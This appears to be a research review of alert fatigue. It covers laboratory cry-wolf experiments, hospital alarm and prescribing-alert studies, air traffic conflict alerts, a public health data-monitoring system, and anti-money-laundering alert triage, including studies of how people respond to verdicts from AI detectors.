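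These comparisons are between separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups within one experiment, but the tasks were almost identical and the change between the first two experiments was very large. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's 2003 review of several of Bliss's own experiments. In those experiments, at most 12% of people gave all-or-nothing responses when they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't. Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For each ten-point rise in precision, the share of alarms people accepted without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. The estimate for checking is much weaker because only three of the studies supplied figures on it.

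Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In the first experiment, everyone in the three groups whose alarms had the lowest precision relied on the green light, which was right at least 86% of the time. In the second, participants checked green lights more often as misses became more common. They checked none when the green light was right 98% of the time and about 40% when it was right 93% of the time.

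The two sets of results may differ because acting on doubts when no alarm sounded took more effort in one setting than in the other. Dixon and colleagues' students could glance at a gauge, and the researchers inferred lower reliance from worse steering. In the chemical plant, participants had to spend eight seconds on a check or, in the first experiment, rework a container without checking it. Slight unease might be enough to prompt a glance but not either of these steps. Also, the groups with the most false alarms had the fewest misses, which could have hidden any effect of false alarms on reliance. Manzey and colleagues say that they did not design the experiments to detect such an effect. False alarms may therefore reduce reliance mainly where people can easily monitor the underlying data.

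### Whether lost trust is the cause

Wiczorek and Manzey measured perceived precision and trust separately to test whether false alarms lead people to ignore alarms by reducing their trust. If so, perceived precision should predict responses much less well once the analysis accounts for trust. They found no such drop. How often people responded had a correlation of 0.65 with perceived precision and only 0.35 with trust.

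Trust ratings were lowest when half the alarms were true and somewhat higher when only 10% were, so participants who ignored most of their alarms reported more trust in them than participants who answered many more. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. They conclude that people who cannot check an alarm may ignore it because this is an efficient use of their time, rather than because they mistrust the system. They cite a 2009 study by Bustamante that also found little evidence that trust linked the share of true alarms to how people responded.

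Schuler's own experiment tracked trust and behaviour over time as 125 students steered with a joystick and looked for people in drone images. The aid's alerts were correct 18% to 67% of the time, depending on the group, and looking at the images took time away from steering. In the 18% group, the share of alerts dismissed without looking rose from 8% in the first quarter of the session to 36% in the last, while the share accepted without looking fell from 26% to 6%. Yet average trust was 48 out of 100 in both quarters. If falling trust had caused the dismissals, the average should have fallen too, unless some students' gains in trust offset others' losses.

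But calculation alone doesn't explain the behaviour either. Schuler estimates that a student who looked at the images lost about four points through worse steering. At 18% precision, looking could gain at most about 0.9 points over dismissing the alert, because a correct answer was worth five points and dismissal was already right 82% of the time. These students still checked 59% of alerts in the last quarter. In the chemical plant experiment, participants who answered some alarms and ignored others also scored worse than they could have. Manzey and colleagues suggest that such people were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and so compromised.

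Some studies do find a close link between trust and responses, including two that Wiczorek and Manzey cite, by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) and by Lees and Lee (2007). The findings may differ partly because studies count different things as trust. Lee and See define trust as an expectation that the system will help when something is at stake, which is close to a belief that its alarms are usually right. If a study measures this belief separately, its trust question may measure only a vaguer feeling, especially if it uses a single rating scale, as Wiczorek and Manzey did.

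In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust matters only when people face a noticeable choice and some risk in depending on the system. Participants who can lose only a few points in a game face little risk, so trust might matter more to a nurse or a pilot. For short laboratory tasks, though, the best-supported explanation is that people respond mainly to how often they think alarms are right and are somewhat reluctant to ignore them completely.

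### People reviewing AI judgements

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people reviewed verdicts they thought came from an AI lie detector. The researchers invented the AI and told participants that it was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They analysed data from 373 participants, who each read ten statements, five of them lies, about events such as operations and car accidents. A slider showed whether the AI judged each statement true or false, and how confidently. Participants then gave their own verdict on an identical slider.

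Participants resisted the AI's accusations of lying much more than its verdicts of truth. When the AI called a statement a lie, they moved the verdict an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but when it called a statement true, they moved the verdict only five points the other way. They also disagreed more with confident accusations than with hesitant ones. This is partly to be expected, because a verdict near the end of the scale leaves more room for disagreement. But disagreement did not grow with confidence when the AI judged statements true, so the extra room cannot be the whole explanation.

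This resistance made the results worse. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the more accurate AI scored 0.90 by itself and 0.76 once participants had the final say. With the weaker AI, human review made no significant difference.

The cry-wolf effect is an unlikely explanation, because ten statements gave participants little experience of false accusations. Participants who thought they could spot lies better than the AI tended to disagree with it more. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume by default that others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Reviewers may therefore resist flags that accuse someone of wrongdoing even before the software gives them reason to distrust it. This caution was a disadvantage when half the statements were lies, but it could help where lies are rare and most accusations are false.

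In contrast, participants in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) mostly accepted an AI scam detector's judgements. They at least partly agreed with it in 86% of 540 judgements, and their average trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5. However, the study had no comparison group, and participants gave their second ratings right after one guided session. Nobody's rating fell, which the paper itself calls suspicious. The study is better evidence that participants liked the detector than that they used it well. It also reveals little about how people treat false flags, because the judgements they agreed with may have been correct.

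### How the laboratory differs from review work

True alarms were far more common in these experiments than in many workplaces. Schuler notes that researchers raise the base rate deliberately, because a short session would otherwise contain too few real problems to study. Even in the 10% group in the chemical plant experiment, a true alarm came about every three minutes. Ndichu and colleagues cite a large organisation where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. An analyst there who checked 50 alerts a day would find a real one about once every 200 working days. No experiment described here shows whether people would keep checking for that long. Manzey and colleagues' participants checked diligently, but they worked with the alarms for less than an hour, and people may not stay as diligent through months of shifts.

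Participants in the chemical-plant task also needed only a click or two to act on an alarm, which may have led them to accept more alarms at high precision than they would if responding took more work. Checking always showed them whether an alarm was true, whereas a professor who looks into an essay flagged as AI-written may not find out who wrote it. Checking would probably reduce the cry-wolf effect less when it is less reliable, but Manzey and colleagues did not test how reliable a check has to be.

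Most participants were students with no professional experience of the task. An experienced nurse or analyst might recognise some false alarms at a glance and dismiss them without missing more real problems. A participant who could see only a red light could not ignore false alarms without also ignoring true ones. Wrong decisions also harmed no one outside the experiment. Fear of blame could make reviewers at work check more flags than these participants did.

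## Hospital records of alarms and prescribing alerts

Hospitals are a good place to study ignored flags because bedside monitors log every alarm and prescribing software records how doctors respond to every warning. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. Yet there was little evidence from hospitals that frequent alarms made staff slower to respond. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for such evidence in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*.

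### Filming nurses at a children's hospital

The researchers filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. Half the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general medical ward. They matched the video to the monitor's log to time how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm. They timed responses only to alarms that might signal a life-threatening problem and sounded while no clinician was in the room.

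An alarm counted as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague at the bedside. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were correct but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were correct and 1% were actionable. The ward's monitors gave 266 heart-rate alarms, of which 87% were correct and none called for action, so more accurate sensors alone would not have made those alarms actionable.

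The researchers then grouped alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous 120 minutes.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time until nurses had answered 90% (minutes) | Modelled response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care** | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| **Intensive care** | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
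| **Intensive care** | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| **Ward** | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| **Ward** | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| **Ward** | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. The values in the last column come from a statistical model that accounts for the whole spread of response times, and they rise with the number of nonactionable alarms in both units. The difference between the middle and highest groups was not statistically significant in either unit.

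Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could other things. Some nurses may have been slow because they were busy with another sick child, and the study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Slow responses may also cause more alarms, since a loose sensor can keep setting off the monitor until someone fixes it. The highest group was meant to capture the alarm rate of the top 5% of patients. With about 20 patients in each unit, its 27 intensive-care alarms may have come from one or two children. Nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

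### A larger study with a different result

Bonafide and a team at the same hospital filmed again between July 2014 and November 2015, recording 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit for 551 hours. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or 1 in 235. This was about one actionable alarm every 11 hours of video. With more data, the team could estimate the effects of several factors together, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous 120 minutes no longer had any clear relationship with response time.

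Other factors did. The overall median, after adjustment, was 10.4 minutes, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports these differences:

| Circumstance | Response time (minutes) | Comparison (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm** | 1.2 | 10.4 for other alarms |
| **Nurse caring for one patient** | 3.5 | 10.6 for nurses with more patients |
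| **Nurse with under a year's experience** | 4.4 | 8.8 for more experienced nurses |
| **Child under the complex care service** | 5.3 | 11.1 for other children |
| **Earlier alarm from the same child had needed action** | 5.5 | 10.7 if none had |
| **No family in the room** | 6.3 | 11.7 with family present |

Nurses also took about 15% longer to respond with each hour of their shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth.

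Nurses seem to have judged which alarms were likely to matter. A child with complex needs, or one whose earlier alarm was serious, is more likely to be in danger. An unanswered alarm is less risky when a parent is at the bedside and can call for help. This resembles the expected-value rule. The burden of a check varies too, since a nurse with several patients has to leave more work undone to make it, and a tired nurse may find it harder. If nurses had simply become habituated, reacting less to the sound the more often they heard it, those who had just heard dozens of useless alarms should have been slower to answer the next one, whatever it was about.

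The hospital's own summary, CHOP's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and attributes this to their skill at predicting which alarms would be important. That explanation may be right, but there were at most 50 such alarms. The definition of "actionable" may also have made the nurses look better at predicting than they were. An alarm has clearly led to treatment if a nurse arrives quickly and helps the child, but if nobody comes and the child recovers unaided, researchers watching the video have to decide whether someone should have come.

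The difference between new and experienced nurses may arise because experienced nurses are better at recognising harmless alarms, or because years of false alarms have made them slower to answer any alarm. The research team suggested that long-term exposure might matter more than exposure in the last two hours. This would make sense if nurses learn from experience how often alarms matter, because a nurse who has heard thousands should hardly change their estimate after another 50. The second study is therefore evidence against short-term habituation on a medical ward, but not against a slower loss of confidence. It also did not test the first study's largest effect, which was in intensive care.

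### Which alarms staff answer

Staff at other hospitals also seem to choose among alarms. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed ten premature babies in private rooms at a Dutch hospital for nearly 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds of only 26% of critical alarms. This is weak evidence of neglect, because many alarms stopped before anyone could have reached the room. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the typical slow-heart-rate alarm six. Alarms were also brief in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of the 565,413 recorded lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

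The Dutch nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms and to unstable babies. The number of alarms mattered less than the reason for them. The baby with the most alarms, 1,573, had a chronic lung disease. Allowing for the type and length of each alarm, the odds that a nurse would respond to this baby were less than a tenth of those for a typical baby in the study. For another baby, who had 1,284 alarms, the odds were 70% higher than typical. The study included only ten babies, so this comparison is just an illustration, but the number of alarms alone would not predict the difference.

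These nurses could also learn about an alarm without walking to the room, because critical alarms went to handheld devices and nurses could look at a central station before responding. In the first Philadelphia study, the nurse's phone showed only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse there had to judge the alarm from memory or interrupt other work to check it, and the laboratory experiments suggest that people ignore more alarms when checking is hard.

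In emergency departments, heavy alarm traffic appears to delay responses to minor alarms far more than to serious ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra second of delay was associated with 128 more alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but with only 4.8 more for low-severity ones. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship is linear, that load adds about one second to the response time for a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds for a low-severity one. Staff can confirm an alarm without attending to the patient, so the actual response may have been worse than these times suggest.

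Response times also leave out alarms that staff have switched off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a research review, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff had disabled or avoided alarms because they had learned from experience that they could not keep up. A hospital that measured only how fast nurses answered the remaining alarms might wrongly conclude that staff could now keep up.

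### Overload or desensitisation

Prescribing alerts and on-screen reminders leave more detailed records than bedside alarms, because each one prompts a known person to respond. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used such records to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. Sending fewer useless alerts should help if overload is the main cause, but changing an alert's appearance or retiring it after a while might work better if the main cause is desensitisation.

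The study covered 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. They received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, the share they accepted was 30% lower in relative terms, so 20% would become 14%. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.60 per visit, while one who gets four and accepts 14% acts on 0.56. On these figures, a fourth reminder doesn't increase the number acted on, perhaps because clinicians have time for only a limited number of extra tasks per visit.

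About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of these repeats. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. Some of this may be consistency rather than fatigue, because a good reason for declining a test may still apply months later.

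Ancker and colleagues counted both results as support for overload, but the evidence is mixed. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, but annual totals measure time pressure poorly, since a part-time doctor can have few visits a year and still be rushed in every one. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload predicts. The researchers suggest that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, might explain this. Unmeasured differences could also explain the main finding, because the study compared different clinicians with different patients and did not experimentally change how many reminders each clinician saw.

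To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. That fall probably happened because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

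Six reminders are not many, and another study did find a decline. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) tracked 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate started at about 50% and fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. It was between 30% and 40% at the end. (Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as 2.7% a week, but that would have left the rate at about 19%.) Referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*.

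This steady fall looks like desensitisation, but physicians may also have been running out of suitable patients. A physician who has already referred the willing patients and ruled out the others has less reason to respond when the alert returns. Physicians may also lose interest in a trial alert sooner than in a vaccination reminder, because the trial alert mainly serves the researchers.

A later and much larger study suggests that alerts can collectively wear people down even when a single alert does not. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, examined an alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. It did not interrupt the physician, who could record a diagnosis or plan, open further guidance, or continue without responding. The data covered 418 physicians and 55,649 visits over 41 months at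 UCLA Health, a California health system.

For about the first 16 months, physicians responded to the alert at 50% to 60% of visits, with little change. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts at the same visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months. Physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts of all kinds in the previous 90 days were much less likely to respond than those who had seen fewer than 125. The odds ratio was 0.38, which would reduce a 38% chance of a response to about 19%. Other alerts at the same visit had a smaller effect, and only among physicians whose recent exposure was in the middle of the range.

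The results from the early months are consistent with Ancker and colleagues' finding that a reminder doesn't necessarily lose its effect with repetition. The later decline doesn't fit either of their explanations well. Overload in the moment should have reduced responses as soon as the extra alerts arrived, but these physicians seem to have become less responsive to alerts in general as their exposure built up. Ancker and colleagues could easily have missed this effect, because the clinicians they studied were already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year before the new ones appeared.

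Murad and colleagues got similar results when they compared each physician with the same physician at other times, so differences between physicians cannot explain the association. They adjusted for features of the physician and patient but not for the date, so some other gradual change in 2019 and 2020 may have contributed. Physicians who ignored the alert may still have treated the patient's depression without recording it there.

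These studies provide stronger evidence that more alerts are linked to fewer responses than they do for any one explanation of the link. Some earlier work did not find the link. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a more recent study with the same result.

### Why an override is not an error

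Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) used a meta-analysis to estimate an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of their drug interaction and allergy alerts.

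Many of the alerts that doctors dismiss are wrong or irrelevant, and accepting one might lead a doctor to stop a treatment that the patient needed. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of alert fatigue than people often assume.

An expert usually has to review each case to decide whether an override was an error. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. At an override rate of 79.8%, doctors dismiss 798 of every 1,000 alerts, and as few as 26 or more than 700 of those dismissals could be mistakes. Differences between hospitals and types of alert probably account for some of this variation, and differences in what reviewers consider appropriate may account for more.

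The reasons that clinicians enter when they override an alert do little to show whether the override was justified. "Will monitor", one of the most common, may describe a real plan or be the quickest option to click. Interviews with clinicians can help explain such choices, but only the patient's record can show whether anyone monitored the patient. Just five of the 44 studies in the review assessed what happened to patients.

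Even when overrides are inappropriate, fatigue may not be the cause. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. They argue that fatigued clinicians would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. These clinicians may have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were, perhaps because of how the software presented them. If so, the hospital should make the danger clearer, since cutting the number of alerts might do little good and could remove some that mattered.

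This test for fatigue is probably too strict. In the Swedish emergency departments, a heavier alarm load slowed responses to minor alarms much more than to serious ones, so people under strain may still distinguish between alerts. But the argument shows why a hospital should find out which overrides are wrong, and why, before it chooses a remedy.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue directly, even in papers about it. Ray and colleagues looked in systematic reviews for definitions precise enough to determine whether alert fatigue was present, expecting to find them there because such reviews have to specify what they are studying. Only one of the 22 reviews they included, by Kane-Gill and colleagues in 2017, had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

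The number of alerts may contribute to fatigue, but it doesn't measure it. If it did, a hospital whose doctors read and correctly answered hundreds of useful alerts would count as having a serious fatigue problem. The other reviews reported figures such as override and acceptance rates without defining fatigue, and only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate. These gaps also make it hard to evaluate programmes that remove alerts, since a fall in alerts or overrides doesn't show that doctors have become better at responding to the rest.

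Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences. A hospital would first need to define the right response to each alert, which might be to accept it, override it or act within a certain time. It would then record how often staff responded appropriately during the baseline period and afterwards, and adjust the comparison for things such as staffing and seasonal workload.

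An invented example shows how this differs from an override rate. Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts a month, of which 200 warrant a change to the prescription. At first they read the alerts carefully, but a year later they accept one in five at random.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted, of 200 alerts that call for a change** | 180 | 40 |
| **Accepted, of 800 that do not** | 20 | 160 |
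| **Override rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **Appropriate responses** | 96% | 68% |

The override rate stays the same even though the doctors have stopped distinguishing good alerts from bad ones, while the proposed measure falls by 28 percentage points. The proposed measure could also stay steady when the override rate rises for a good reason, such as doctors correctly dismissing alerts because the software produces more irrelevant ones.

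Ray and colleagues call their measure hypothetical and say that researchers still need to test it. None of the studies above fully meets its requirements. Murad and colleagues come closest, with a long stable period, a lasting fall and adjustments for several other influences, but they counted any use of the alert as a response without judging whether it was appropriate. Having experts judge this is expensive, and Ancker and colleagues considered it unfeasible for more than a million alerts, but a hospital could have experts judge a random sample.

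Ray and colleagues list distrust, overload and desensitisation as possible mechanisms for a fall in appropriate responses. Any of the three could produce the same fall, so even measuring it well would not identify the cause. Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether the fall goes along with separate measures of each mechanism. The size of the fall also matters, because even a trivial change can be statistically significant in a very large dataset.

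The need for a baseline is a bigger obstacle, because many alert systems have been running for years. Staff who were already ignoring alerts when measurement began would show no further decline in acceptance. The New York clinicians accepted almost no drug alerts in any year of the study, so their acceptance rate could hardly fall, however tired of the alerts they were.

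## Field studies in air traffic control, public health, banking and child welfare

A field study found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers in the United States, although they receive many false alerts, as hospital staff do. By contrast, public health reviewers at one research group abandoned their alerts altogether. Differences in what reviewers can see for themselves and in how many flags they receive may explain much of this contrast.

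### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when radar software predicts that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long this took, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

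Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but this did not appear to weaken controllers' responses. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones and responded no later, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close to each other. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert, so distrust of it could not delay those responses. Controllers can act this early because they watch the traffic on radar all the time and can spot a developing conflict without help.

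An earlier study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*). Controllers made no response to 62% of alerts on routes between airports and 44% of those near airports. Of the 394 aircraft that got a response, 67% got it before the alert. When the first response was a warning to a pilot about nearby traffic and came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds.

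None of the unanswered alerts led to an official error, although figures like these might look like alarm fatigue in a hospital log. Many alerts involved military or training flights that had arranged their movements with controllers in advance. Others ended within seconds, before any instruction could have taken effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers who waited were usually watching to see whether the aircraft needed to change course.

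They estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. The higher figure, for routes between airports, matches the total of the 62% of alerts that got no response and the 67% of the remaining 38% for which the controller had already acted. Both estimates are much higher than the 47% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false, mainly because an alert can be correct and still give the controller no new information. They may also be too high, because this method would count an alert as unnecessary even if it prompted a controller to look again at two aircraft and rightly decide to wait.

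Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitise controllers, but they base this on research in other fields. They had no errors in their sample to examine, so they could not test whether controllers were overlooking real dangers. Wickens and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested for a cry-wolf effect. However, they compared only five facilities and could have missed a modest effect. Their comparison also would not have shown whether controllers at all five had become less responsive over the years. Because 53% of the alerts were true, compared with the 1% to 13% of alarms that needed action in the first Philadelphia hospital study, the result doesn't show how controllers would treat alerts that were nearly always wrong.

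Controllers also sometimes knew why an alert was false. In one recording, a pilot asked why a normal landing approach set off low-altitude warnings. The controller, who didn't know whether anyone would ever fix the problem, replied that the software had the wrong altitudes for the area. Someone who knows the cause of a false alert can dismiss it without doubting the others. Controllers could silence alerts from the keyboard, but Allendoerfer and colleagues report that controllers and their supervisors worried about being blamed if an error followed. This fits the argument that blame for misses helps keep alert systems too sensitive.

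### The collision over the Potomac River

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A conflict alert had started about 26 seconds earlier. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), controllers told investigators that conflict alerts were "pretty common" at the tower and often sounded for aircraft that were not in conflict. Five separate alerts had sounded in the 18 minutes before the collision.

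The controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and then told the Army crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment, blocking part of the message, and the crew never heard the instruction. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the safety board, Wilson (2026) called desensitisation "a concern" at the tower but did not identify it as a cause of the accident.

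The controller's understanding of the traffic was also wrong. The helicopter crew had taken responsibility for keeping clear of the jet by sight, but they did not have the right aircraft in view. The controller expected that they did and had little reason to doubt it, because crews at this airport had so often kept clear of each other by sight. Independent information therefore protects against false alerts, but it can also mislead a controller into thinking that a true alert is under control. The alert did little to correct the controller's mistake, because it looked the same whether the danger was slight or extreme. The NTSB (2026) has since recommended that alerts show how severe a conflict is.

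### Reviewers who went back to manual inspection

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects public health data such as counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its reviewers look for unusual figures, which may be an early sign of an outbreak or just a mistake in someone's reporting. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, describe how three reviewers stopped using alerts for this work and later adopted a different system. (This is Ananya Joshi, not the Joshi who studied alarms in Dutch newborn care.)

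The group first tried software that flagged any figure too many standard deviations from its recent average. It produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and the ones reviewers read gave them little reason to keep reading. Grouping the alerts did not help, because nobody could know in advance whether to group them by region, disease measure or something else, and a poor choice hid important events.

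The reviewers went back to looking through charts by hand and worked this way for 120 weeks. They chose what to inspect partly by intuition, influenced by things like what they had heard on the news. They typically found one or two events in a session and missed others, especially in small regions and in data that the software didn't display first. Health officials had wanted every region to have a chance of being inspected systematically, so abandoning the alerts did some harm even though most of them were useless.

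Reviewers who found nothing interesting among the day's alerts could not tell whether the day was quiet or someone had set the threshold badly. In an invented example, 20 of 20,000 alerts are important and a reviewer reads 50 at random. There is about a 95% chance that none of them will be important, so the day will usually look to the reviewer like one with no important events. The reviewer would have to read about 3,000 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding an important one.

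Even reading every alert would not reveal important events that the software had failed to flag. The threshold also needed constant adjustment, because health agencies changed how they reported data and the volume of data fluctuated. A reviewer could not rely on an estimate of the system's precision learned over several weeks, as in the Beta model described earlier, because precision might already have changed. Even with adjustment, the software could miss unfamiliar anomalies, because people tended to tune it to catch the kinds they already knew about.

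The redesigned system used a ranked list instead of a threshold. Software scored each figure by how far it departed from what the group expected, and put the most unusual at the top. Reviewers could start there and stop when the items no longer seemed worth their time. If the ranking is sound, finding nothing of interest in the first 20 items is fairly good evidence of a quiet day, whereas the same result from 20 unordered alerts would be very little evidence either way. The group also added filters, a map of where unusual figures were concentrated, and a display of how each score had changed as agencies revised their data.

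Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand, with up to 49 in one session, and did not have to correct any entries. Joshi and colleagues present this as a gain over "traditional alert-based methods", but they compared it with the manual inspection used after the alerts failed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better ranked items are than alerts.

The group had also tried a bare ranked list for 30 weeks, and reviewers were about five times as fast with the full system as with that list. This implies that ranking alone made them roughly ten times as fast as manual inspection, and that the new displays and easier record-keeping accounted for the rest. The figures are rough and come from three reviewers, and the people who built the system also evaluated it. Reviewers recorded more events per minute, but the study could not directly measure whether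 they missed fewer important ones. It is also unclear whether reviewers were more engaged. Joshi and colleagues infer this partly from reviewers spending longer on each item after each change, but a more complicated screen could have the same effect.

Because the reviewers could stop using the system at any time, this is one of the clearest records of people abandoning alerts. Staff who must respond to every flag could be just as sceptical, but they would have to show it in some other way.

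### Money-laundering alerts at banks

According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a bank analyst must quickly decide whether each money-laundering alert has an innocent explanation, needs continued monitoring or should become a case for deeper investigation. Banks must also keep records of these decisions that satisfy regulators. An analyst who distrusts the alerts therefore can't leave them unopened, and is more likely to close them with a standard explanation after a brief look.

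Most of the alerts seem to be false, but the published figures are weak. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of one bank, puts the industry-wide share at over 90%. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) reports it can exceed 98%. Both took their figures from earlier work, and neither measured what share of alerts led to a report to the authorities.

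Even a careful count of false alarms would be hard to interpret, because the analyst usually decides which alerts are false. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes the usual practice, in which investigators judge each alert to be suspicious or false and file a report on every suspicious one. If a tired analyst dismisses a real case, the bank records another false alarm. The software's measured precision falls, which seems to justify the analyst's low opinion of it. Software trained on such decisions may then repeat the mistake.

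An analyst has few other ways to discover an error. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out that money laundering has no direct victim, so it can go unnoticed for longer than credit card fraud, where a customer may soon complain. Launderers also change their methods to avoid detection. In the United States, for example, banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller ones. Even if a certain kind of alert used to be false, an analyst may therefore be wrong to assume that it still is.

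Some banks have tested a second layer of software that decides which alerts analysts see. At the bank in the case study, 70 to 100 rules generate the alerts, and a statistical model then scores those from the simpler rules. In one trial the bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and in another it used the scores to decide which to review first. A separate team evaluated the alerts that the software closed. The regular investigators never saw those alerts, so they could not have noticed if the software began closing real cases.

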